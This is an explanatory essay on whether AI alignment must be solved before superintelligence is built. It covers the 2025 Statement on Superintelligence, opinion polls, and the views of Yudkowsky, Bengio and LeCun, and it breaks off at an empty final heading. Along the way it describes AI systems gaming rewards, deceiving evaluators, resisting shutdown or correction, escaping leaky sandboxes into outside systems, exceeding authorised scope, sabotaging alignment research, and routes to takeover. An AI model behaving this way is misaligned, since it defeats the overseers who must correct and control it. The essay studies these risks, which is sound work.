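# Must alignment be solved before superintelligence is built?

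## The question and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

Most people in the current debate use "superintelligence" to mean AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Nobody has built such a system, but several leading AI companies say they aim to build one in the coming decade. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value, including in situations its training never covered. The dispute is over whether good evidence of alignment has to come before anyone builds superintelligence, or whether engineers can only get that evidence by building it.

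In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a small example of misalignment. The company's researchers had trained an AI agent on a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for its score, which a boat in this game earns by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players by about 20 percent. The goal the researchers had written down differed from the one they meant, and the agent was good enough at the game to exploit the difference. In a video game this is funny and easy to fix, because someone can notice the problem, change the reward and train the agent again.

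Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, hold the safety-first view that nobody should build superintelligence until there is strong reason to think it will be safe, mainly because the first serious failure might be impossible to correct. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, holds the iterative view that engineers reach safety by building, testing and correcting successive systems. Most AI company leaders were long closer to LeCun's view, although several called for a slower pace in 2026.

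### The Statement and its signatories

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a statement of the safety-first view short enough for very different people to sign. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support going ahead. Because both conditions must be met, the public could refuse a system that every scientist thought safe. A short preamble distinguishes superintelligence from "innovative AI tools", which the signatories welcome, and gives the statement's purpose as creating common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

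The signatories are an unusual mix, as the institute intended. The scientists include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The institute counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories at the launch (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*) and eight by the end of the month (Future of Life Institute, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*). The political figures include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and seven former members of Congress. The religious signatories include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti. Prince Harry and Meghan also signed.

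O'Brien (2025), reporting the launch for the Associated Press, described Google, OpenAI and Meta as the letter's targets. Some researchers at those companies and at Anthropic signed it, but the companies' chiefs did not. Harrison Dupré, in *Steves Unite*, noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Amodei, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, the White House adviser David Sacks and Elon Musk had not signed. The number of signatures kept growing after the news coverage faded. A count on the Statement's site reached 71,390, including 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters showed 134,015 by June 2026.

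Musk's absence stands out because he had signed the institute's earlier and blunter letter. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, the institute asked every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures for it. No major lab stopped, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that developers have since trained systems substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. Musk launched a rival AI company, xAI, within months. Company leaders were willing to acknowledge the danger but not to commit to a halt. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune (2023) reported, but in May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that ranked the risk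 of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) thinks the 2023 letter did lasting damage because opponents spent years using it to mock anyone worried about advanced AI. The new demand seems to address this problem. The 2023 signatories set a fixed period and drew their line at a model already on sale, so the next round of training would have crossed it, whereas the 2025 signatories set no date and drew their line at a kind of system that did not exist. Mowshowitz, who refused to sign the first letter but signed the second, points out that people who believe superintelligence is many years off should expect to lose almost nothing from the prohibition in the meantime. However, this design leaves nobody able to say exactly where the line falls. Even the institute's own launch release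 defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and a system could meet that definition without meeting the Statement's.

### What the public wants

The institute released the Statement with a poll that bears directly on the second condition. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 US adults, reached by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The Future of Life Institute's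 *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) leads with the finding that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or opposed it altogether. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible, which the institute equates with the status quo.

The 64 percent combines two opinions. Thirty percent of respondents said "never", which leaves about 34 percent for the position the Statement's signatories take, a prohibition that can end. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, said that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone who did not pick the fastest option, including about 11 percent who were content to leave development to normal business processes and others who were ambivalent or unsure. The poll is good evidence that few Americans want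 a race, but weaker evidence of what they want instead.

A poll from outside the institute is more useful on that second matter. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters through opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. 82 percent agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8 percent disagreed. Asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 66 percent chose the standards and 21 percent the ban. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent no regulation.

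The 21 percent figure does not measure support for the Statement, because the ban in that question covers anything stronger than current models. That is closer to the 2023 letter than to a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, the gap between 82 and 21 percent suggests that many people who agree with "not until it is safe" have strict rules in mind and would be surprised to hear that they had endorsed a halt.

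In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 70 percent wanted society to prioritize safety research more than it did, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

### Three meanings of "solved"

A rule that alignment must be solved first needs a way to tell when it has been solved. People on the safety-first side use at least three standards for this, and they do not always notice when they switch between them.

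The strictest standard is a proof or, failing that, a calculated upper limit on the risk. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argues for this by comparison with nuclear power, where an operator has to show a regulator by calculation that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely. In interviews, Russell has suggested a ceiling on the risk of human extinction on the order of one in 100 million per year. Some AI company leaders have publicly estimated the overall danger at 10 or even 25 percent, far above that ceiling.

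*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Russell, Bengio, Tegmark and others, sketches how such a limit might work. Engineers would need a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system stays within the specification if the model is right. But the model may be wrong. Suppose the verifier shows that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below *p* when the model is right, and there is a chance *q* that the model omits something important. Then the upper bound on the total risk is about *p* + *q*. With *p* at one in 100 million and *q* at one in 100, that bound is still about one in 100, so the proof gives little assurance. Reactor engineers keep *q* down with decades of data on how pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data for superintelligence, or a formal definition of harm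 that other researchers accept. Mowshowitz, though he signed the statement, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

The Statement's standard is expert consensus. This usefully avoids tying safety to one technical method, since scientists could be persuaded by proofs, experiments or both. But someone must decide who counts as a relevant scientist, how large a majority is "broad", and who does the counting, and the signatories have settled none of this. There is plainly no consensus today. Bengio and Hinton signed, while LeCun has called fears of extinction "complete B.S." (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 assessment of Meta). The signatories also want agreement that superintelligence *will* be done safely, which is partly a forecast of how companies and governments will behave. A later declaration,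 which Ekō hosts as *Say No To Reckless AI*, makes the same demand with *can* in place of *will*. The difference matters because scientists might agree that a safe method exists long before they trust every developer to use it.

A third standard breaks the problem into steps. Developers define capability thresholds in advance, such as when a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon or do most of the work of AI research. They test for those capabilities, and a system that crosses a threshold may proceed only with safeguards they can show are sufficient for that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written internal policies of this kind, and OpenAI's leaders proposed a shared version for the industry in November 2026. This is the only one of the three standards that anyone has put into practice, and it suits both the iterative and safety-first views.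 But each company has chosen its own thresholds and largely judges its own safeguards. Tests can also miss a model's abilities, particularly if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Evidence from one level may not apply to the next, which matters most at the level where a system could overpower the people testing it.

### Objections and replies

Critics first attacked the Statement's vagueness. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently worked on AI in the Trump White House, called it counterproductive and argued that any concrete policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign". By Mowshowitz's account, the "until proven safe" clause bothered Ball more than the prohibition. Ball could not see how existing research would proceed under that clause, and would have kept quiet if the signatories had said "never". Tegmark replied that reformers were right to demand an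 end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander likewise defended stating a shared value first and drafting the policy afterwards. Ball answered, correctly, that child labour rules are much easier to implement. The comparison is also weak because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but would have to recognise a superintelligence before it existed to enforce this prohibition.

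The institute has since become more specific. Its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), writing in September in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country for licences that oblige companies to guarantee safety and control before development and again before release. He also asked for liability for companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements would lose access to a country's market. A legislature could draft these measures, so the charge that the campaign has no policy no longer holds. But the test is still missing, because a licensing office would have to decide what counts as a guarantee, and it would face the same three standards.

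Ball also objects that an effective prohibition would need a global body to enforce it, because if one country holds back, another may build superintelligence anyway. He fears the power of such a body more than uncoordinated development. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the argument and described the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, replied that governments already ban technologies they deem unsafe without centralising power. Russell denied that the proposal is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Aguirre's list fits that description fairly well, since it consists of steps that countries could take separately. It is less clear whether separate national rules would be enough against a determined developer abroad. The institute's supporters also use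 the concern about power as an argument against development. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 65 percent of respondents thought that concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it.

Some scholars of AI ethics object to the focus on superintelligence itself. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized the 2023 letter on grounds that apply equally to the 2025 statement. They argued that talk of hypothetical superhuman minds draws attention from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power in a few hands, and that it flatters the companies by exaggerating what their products can do. The institute has responded mostly by widening its campaigns. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter on "Both Present Harms and Emerging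 Threats", and the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Such endorsements do not by themselves show that people can attend to both kinds of harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi provided better evidence in 2025, when they published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about it, and their concern about present harms did not fall. However, the experiments measured the opinions of ordinary readers, and the critics object at least as much to how legislators and funders spend their time.

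## Why Yudkowsky and Bengio say safety must come first

Yudkowsky and Bengio hold the safety-first view for different reasons. Yudkowsky thinks current methods would almost certainly produce a superintelligence that kills everyone. Bengio thinks nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, and that this uncertainty is reason enough not to take the risk.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the argument in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 2022 essay sets a low standard for success. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and asks for neither a proof of safety nor perfect values. Yudkowsky also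 thinks researchers would work out which alignment ideas succeed if they had a century and unlimited retries. But Yudkowsky argues that they are not on course to do it in time with their current methods, when a failure could kill them.

The argument starts with training. Engineers score a system's behaviour numerically and repeatedly adjust the system to improve the score. This favours systems that behave well in training, but it gives engineers no reliable way to choose, or even check, the goal behind the behaviour. Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on a very simple score, the spread of their genes, but people did not come to want that. They wanted things that usually led to it, such as sex. The difference hardly mattered for most of prehistory, but contraception now lets people have sex without having children. Scores based on human approval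 have a further flaw, because a system can earn a high score by deceiving the people who award it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks evolution is a weak comparison because engineers can shape training deliberately. His reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), compares training to animal breeding instead. If breeders selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, Christiano expects the resulting people would stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour. With careful breeders, the method might break down only far beyond current human abilities. This is less reassuring about superintelligence than about modest systems, because superintelligence is by definition far beyond those abilities.

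Suppose a system has ended up with a goal its makers did not intend. As Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), "goal" is shorthand for the system behaving as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, whether or not it experiences anything. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal. A capable system would therefore have reason to resist correction, and to behave well and wait while it was too weak to resist openly. Researchers at MIRI looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to get itself shut down, and failed to find one. Christiano seems right to reply that one small institute's failure is not much evidence that the problem is unworkable.

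Engineers cannot train a dangerous system by letting it do lethal things and marking those as errors. They have to train and test it where mistakes are harmless, then rely on the results where mistakes are not. Yudkowsky expects many results not to carry over, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one never had. For example, testing a system too weak to plan a deception doesn't reveal whether it would deceive its testers if it could. If deception emerges about midway through the sequence of superintelligence's alignment problems, roughly half of those problems will first appear when systems are already hiding them. Researchers can deliberately produce some of these problems early, in weak systems, but Yudkowsky thinks that training against these early versions would produce narrow fixes that would fail in a system that thought very differently.

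The final premise is that humanity gets only one critical try. The first system able to overpower people must already be aligned, because nobody could correct it after it failed. Yudkowsky's usual example is a system that designs self-replicating nanomachines and pays an unwitting person to mix the ingredients. Another example is a system that breaks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a detailed extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they stress in the book's online *Resources for Part II* that it is not a prediction. The argument requires only that a system have some way, not necessarily one of these, to win a conflict with people and keep them from recovering.

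### What finality does to the odds

A hypothetical example shows why this premise matters. Suppose developers build 50 systems, each able to overpower humanity, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that none of them does so is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, developers would have to cut the risk from each system to about 1 in 5,000.

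If the failures are survivable, engineers facing the same 1 percent risk would expect about one failure in every hundred systems, and they could investigate each failure and make later systems safer. The initial error rate matters less because it can fall.

The 60 percent figure assumes that the systems fail independently. If they instead share one alignment method that works for all of them or for none, a 1 percent chance that the method is flawed leaves a 99 percent chance of avoiding disaster. But avoiding disaster then depends on having the right method before the first system runs, which is Yudkowsky's point. He also puts the risk from that first system far above 1 percent. The arithmetic shows that even someone much more optimistic has reason to worry about a long series of irreversible gambles.

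### Bengio's Scientist AI

In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio admits that for years he minimised colleagues' warnings about these risks, until ChatGPT made that too hard to continue.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the danger comes from combining superhuman ability with agency, the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world. Intelligence does not require agency, since a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but cannot act. Current training combines the two because models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals, including staying alive, and developers then reward the models for results and for human approval. An agent that had picked up a goal of self-preservation might keep a bargain with people while neither side could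 be sure of defeating the other, but Bengio and colleagues see no reason to expect it to keep the bargain after that. Because the harm could extend to human extinction and nobody can estimate the odds, they invoke the precautionary principle and conclude that people should not build superintelligent agents unless they first find a way to make them safe by design.

Their alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would estimate what is true without pursuing goals. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. The system's central component is a Predictor. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05. The designers have two main ways of keeping goals out of the Predictor.

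One approach is to sort the Predictor's training data. Measurements, proofs and program outputs enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that someone made a claim, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. If a forum post contains a threat or a lie, the Predictor learns to explain why someone wrote it, rather than to write similar things.

The other is never to reward the Predictor in training for the effects of its answers. A footballer who wants to predict a match correctly can forecast a defeat and then play badly. A predictor scored on how its forecasts turn out might likewise learn to steer events. The designers therefore score the Predictor only against fixed data collected in advance. It can still forecast what would happen if someone acted on its answer, but its score doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

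This ability to forecast consequences makes the guardrail possible. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. Before releasing that estimate, separate software has the Predictor estimate how likely the release is to cause harm, compared with releasing nothing. If the result is, say, 30 percent, the software withholds the first estimate. The same check could cover other companies' agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the guardrail compares the predicted harm with a set limit before letting the agent proceed. The paper also calls for independent checks elsewhere in the system, in case the Predictor is wrong.

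### What LawZero has shown

LawZero launched in June 2025. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff, and its immediate aim was a guardrail that could attach to existing models (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*).

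So far its main result is theoretical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that score equally well in training, before training favours any of them, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards that pattern.

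The proof is useful because it identifies what has to be true, but both expectations are based on argument rather than measurement. Bengio and colleagues have specified what the data-sorting step must achieve but have not yet supplied a complete method for it. They also accept that a Predictor might have beliefs it could not put into words, and that goal-seeking might survive in those beliefs. Yudkowsky's doubt about training therefore applies to the Predictor too, since a good score does not reveal the process that produced it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and promises experiments to test those assumptions.

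Even a perfectly honest Predictor could become part of an agent if a user repeatedly asked it which action would best achieve some goal, carried out the action and entered what happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 paper and propose to prevent it with guardrails, security and law. They also accept that competition favours agents, because companies and armies want systems that act on their own. They hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get most of AI's benefits without agents. This is plausible for medical research, where a good hypothesis is valuable in itself, but much less so where customers are paying for a system to act.

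A guardrail also has to work on the one critical try. It must recognise a disastrous plan the first time an agent able to overpower people proposes one, even if the agent understands the plan better than the guardrail does. Bengio's approach makes safety depend on the guardrail, which should be easier to trust than the agent. That would be real progress if LawZero can build such a guardrail.

### Where they differ

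Yudkowsky wants governments to halt development worldwide. In the 2022 essay, he argued that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time, because others would reach the same capability within about two years as chips spread and algorithms improved. A safe but limited AI does not stop the next developer from building a dangerous one. Bengio, who signed the Statement, wants a different kind of AI, Scientist AI, built first. The same objection applies to it unless laws require its use or it helps researchers find a safe way to build something stronger, and Bengio hopes for both.

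Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed, argued in 2025 that people cannot expect to dominate systems smarter than themselves and should work out how to make those systems care about them, as a mother cares for her baby. In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and more than 400 colleagues called for models capable of hacking to stay offline by default, as Kervin (2026) reported in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*.

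### Critics of the one critical try

Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky grants that people can gather plenty of information from weaker systems, so their actual disagreement is about how useful that information is.

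Christiano thinks research on weaker systems is very valuable, because researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study deception in systems too weak to do much harm. Solving deception would let them see the problems it would have hidden, and if they can't solve it, alignment will fail anyway. This answers Yudkowsky's point about hidden problems well, provided researchers can tell that they have succeeded. Christiano also sees no reason to expect one drastic jump from weak to strong systems, because engineers can keep training a system for alignment as its abilities grow. He thinks that before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, it should be able to do useful alignment research that helps make later, stronger systems safe.

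However, Christiano is not optimistic about how companies will behave. He thinks they can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less.

Other critics question whether a powerful system would turn on people at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a system could have very strange motives and still follow instructions safely whenever the stakes were high. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists his paper among the critiques of the book. His argument fits Yudkowsky's own low standard of success, which requires only that some people survive, not that the machine have human values. But engineers would still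 have to make that safe behaviour hold in situations they could not test.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the inference that an AI with goals will seek power. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that pessimists mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof. He says they assume an AI will pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas the models Anthropic studies have a messier, more human-like mixture of motives. Bengio uses the kind of reasoning Amodei distrusts, arguing that larger models trained for longer search better for ways to achieve their goals, so the way to anticipate them is to ask what a rational goal-seeker would do. Amodei's objection is fair against anyone who treats disaster as certain, but it does not show that the danger is small. Amodei accepts that some models may develop coherent and destructive aims in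 less predictable ways.

These replies may lower the chance that the first critical try goes badly, but they do not give anyone a second one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the gap as one between failures people can observe and learn from and a point where "failure kills the observer". Gradual progress can still cross that gap. A new system might be only slightly more capable than the one before it, yet be the first with a real chance of taking over. Most of what engineers learned from the earlier system will probably still apply, but they will never have seen how a system behaves when it could win. A system that had behaved well only because it was too weak to win would have passed the same tests as an aligned one. Engineers also may not know which system is the critical one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone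 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that any warnings beforehand will probably be unclear.

Christiano agrees about finality, so the dispute is less about that than about whether alignment methods that work on weaker systems will keep working on stronger ones. Yudkowsky's position is hard to test, because he would expect a weak system to behave well whether or not the methods would work on a stronger one. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu raise this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their critique of the book. It is a good objection to a confident prediction of extinction, but it is not evidence that developers' methods will work on stronger systems.

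## LeCun's turbojet argument and learning safety by building

LeCun thinks the safety-first view has the order of engineering wrong, because nobody can make a machine safe before there is a design for it. In Paris in June 2023, he argued that asking people to discuss AI safety now is like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*.

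Yann LeCun argues that nobody in 1930 could have known which parts of a turbojet would fail, because turbojets did not exist yet. Engineers had to build them first, and it took decades of finding and removing faults before passengers could cross an ocean safely. Human-level AI does not exist yet either. In a TIME interview published as *Yann LeCun*, he said researchers have not begun to solve the safety problem because they do not yet have a good design for a superintelligent system. He expects safety to come from refining a design once someone has one.

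LeCun told the Paris audience that people are "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems nobody has tested in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. TechSpot quotes him as saying that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." This sounds close to the safety-first view, but it relies on two assumptions that Yudkowsky doubts, that testing will reveal dangers and that developers will stop when it does.

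LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and a professor at New York University. He is still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, he said in an interview for Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He said AI improves gradually across many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people, according to Park (2026), in the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule Over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*.

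### Objective-driven AI

LeCun agrees with his critics that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are unsafe. Developers make bad answers rarer by training a model on examples of good ones. But users can ask an endless variety of questions, so some will always fall outside the training, as he explains in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. He wants to replace these models with what he calls objective-driven AI.

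Such a system would have a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. To plan, the system would run many sequences of actions through the world model before acting. A task objective would score how close each predicted outcome comes to what the user asked for, and guardrail objectives would rule out any sequence predicted to break a limit at any step. The system would then choose the best-scoring sequence from those that remain.

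A household robot fetching coffee might encounter someone standing in the corridor. If it predicts that the shortest route would lead to a collision, the guardrail excludes that route and the robot goes around. It can do this even if its training never included that corridor, which is an advantage over correcting a language model case by case.

LeCun told TIME that a system like this could not, "by construction", produce an output that violates its guardrails. But the system can only check the outcomes it predicts. If its world model wrongly predicts that the person will step aside, a plan that causes a collision will pass the check. The guardrails also have to capture what people mean by harm. LeCun thinks writing them is somewhat like writing laws for people, but laws work partly because lawbreakers are rarely much more capable than everyone else. A better planner would be better at finding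 plans that satisfy a guardrail's wording but defeat its purpose, as the boat-racing agent did with its score.

LeCun's own version has a further difficulty. Because predicting every detail of the physical world is impossible, his world models would make predictions in an abstract representation that they learn themselves. Engineers would therefore have to work out how that representation encodes "a person gets hurt". They might manage it, but until they do, the guardrail could fail because they have misread the representation.

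LeCun also doubts that an intelligent machine would want power. He told TIME that orangutans are clever but have no desire to dominate anyone, because they are not a social species. His example addresses the claim that intelligence brings a drive to dominate, but Yudkowsky and Bengio argue instead that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. A good planner could realize this without wanting to dominate anyone, and its guardrails would have to keep it from acting on that knowledge.

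### How far the comparison holds

LeCun's choice of 1930 is awkward because there was already a turbojet design on paper to discuss that year. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, filed a patent for one in January 1930. He first ran an engine in April 1937, and a German aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, made the first turbojet flight in August 1939. LeCun is right, though, that nobody in 1930 could have foreseen most of the failures. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators recovered wreckage, put another fuselage through repeated pressure cycles in a water tank until it split, and identified metal fatigue as the cause. Later designers used these findings.

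TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers died because of this kind of trial and error. Each crash killed a limited number of people, and others could investigate it. If AI failures are limited in the same way, developers can learn from them, and the comparison supports the iterative view. But if there is only one critical try, as some claim, a failure would leave nobody able to investigate it or correct the design. LeCun answers that tests and gradual progress will expose the danger earlier, so his case depends on how good the tests are.

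In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems they had no permission to enter. Both sides cite these failures, which people survived and could study. LeCun told Forlini that they were "totally preventable" because the agents did what they were asked to do, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the cause, but some of the world's most experienced developers built those sandboxes, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence in 2023 that AI would be sandboxed before it had power.

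OpenAI's next step supports LeCun better. The company built a test based on the incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. Developers can evidently correct a known failure from one model to the next, but the result is weaker evidence about failures they have not yet seen.

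The history of alignment methods also supports LeCun's argument. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, observes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's progress on alignment has usually accompanied progress in AI generally. Training on human feedback was key to making the early assistants, and researchers could monitor models' written reasoning only once models began to produce it. It is hard to see how anyone could have fully developed either method in advance.

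But "not yet invented" describes AI much less well in 2026 than it did in 2023. LeCun predicted then that developers would almost completely abandon language models within a few years. Instead, in September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and revealed that a stronger unreleased model had proved a result that settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). LeCun still sees no path from language models to human-level intelligence, as he told the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026 (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*). In Seoul, however, he said that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software. Those two skills matter a great deal for building better AI. Pachocki also points out that a system can become very dangerous if it exceeds people at enough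 things, even if it doesn't exceed them at everything.

Superintelligence does not exist yet. If it grows out of today's models, researchers can already test something like an early version of it, as Whittle tested his engine on the bench, and it is no longer too early to ask how it fails. If LeCun is right that it needs a different design, much of what they learn from language models may not apply, and they will have to start again on a more capable kind of machine.

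### Using each generation to align the next

Researchers at AI companies who hold the iterative view often plan to align one generation of AI as well as they can, then use it to help align the next. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, check that it was aligned, and run it at enormous scale. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team.

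Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Pachocki says OpenAI's most urgent priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. They gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents had outperformed human researchers and reached a score of 0.97, where 1 meant doing as well as a model trained on the correct answers. The agents' work cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

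The obvious objection is that the plan is circular. People want the AI's help because they do not know how to align a stronger system, but they can use that help only if they trust the AI or can check its work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this could go wrong. An AI might honestly try its best and still produce research with flaws that nobody notices. Or an AI that is scheming, meaning that it deliberately hides its aims, might put flaws where its evaluators are least likely to look.

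Supporters reply that checking research may be easier than producing it. A mathematician can verify a proof they could never have found, and an engineer can run a proposed training method and measure the result. If checking is easier, that would support Christiano's hope of getting help with alignment from AI that is not yet dangerous. Carlsmith suggests automating experimental work first and using it to improve the methods of checking everything else. How much AI can help depends on how much of alignment research people can check.

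### What automated researchers have achieved

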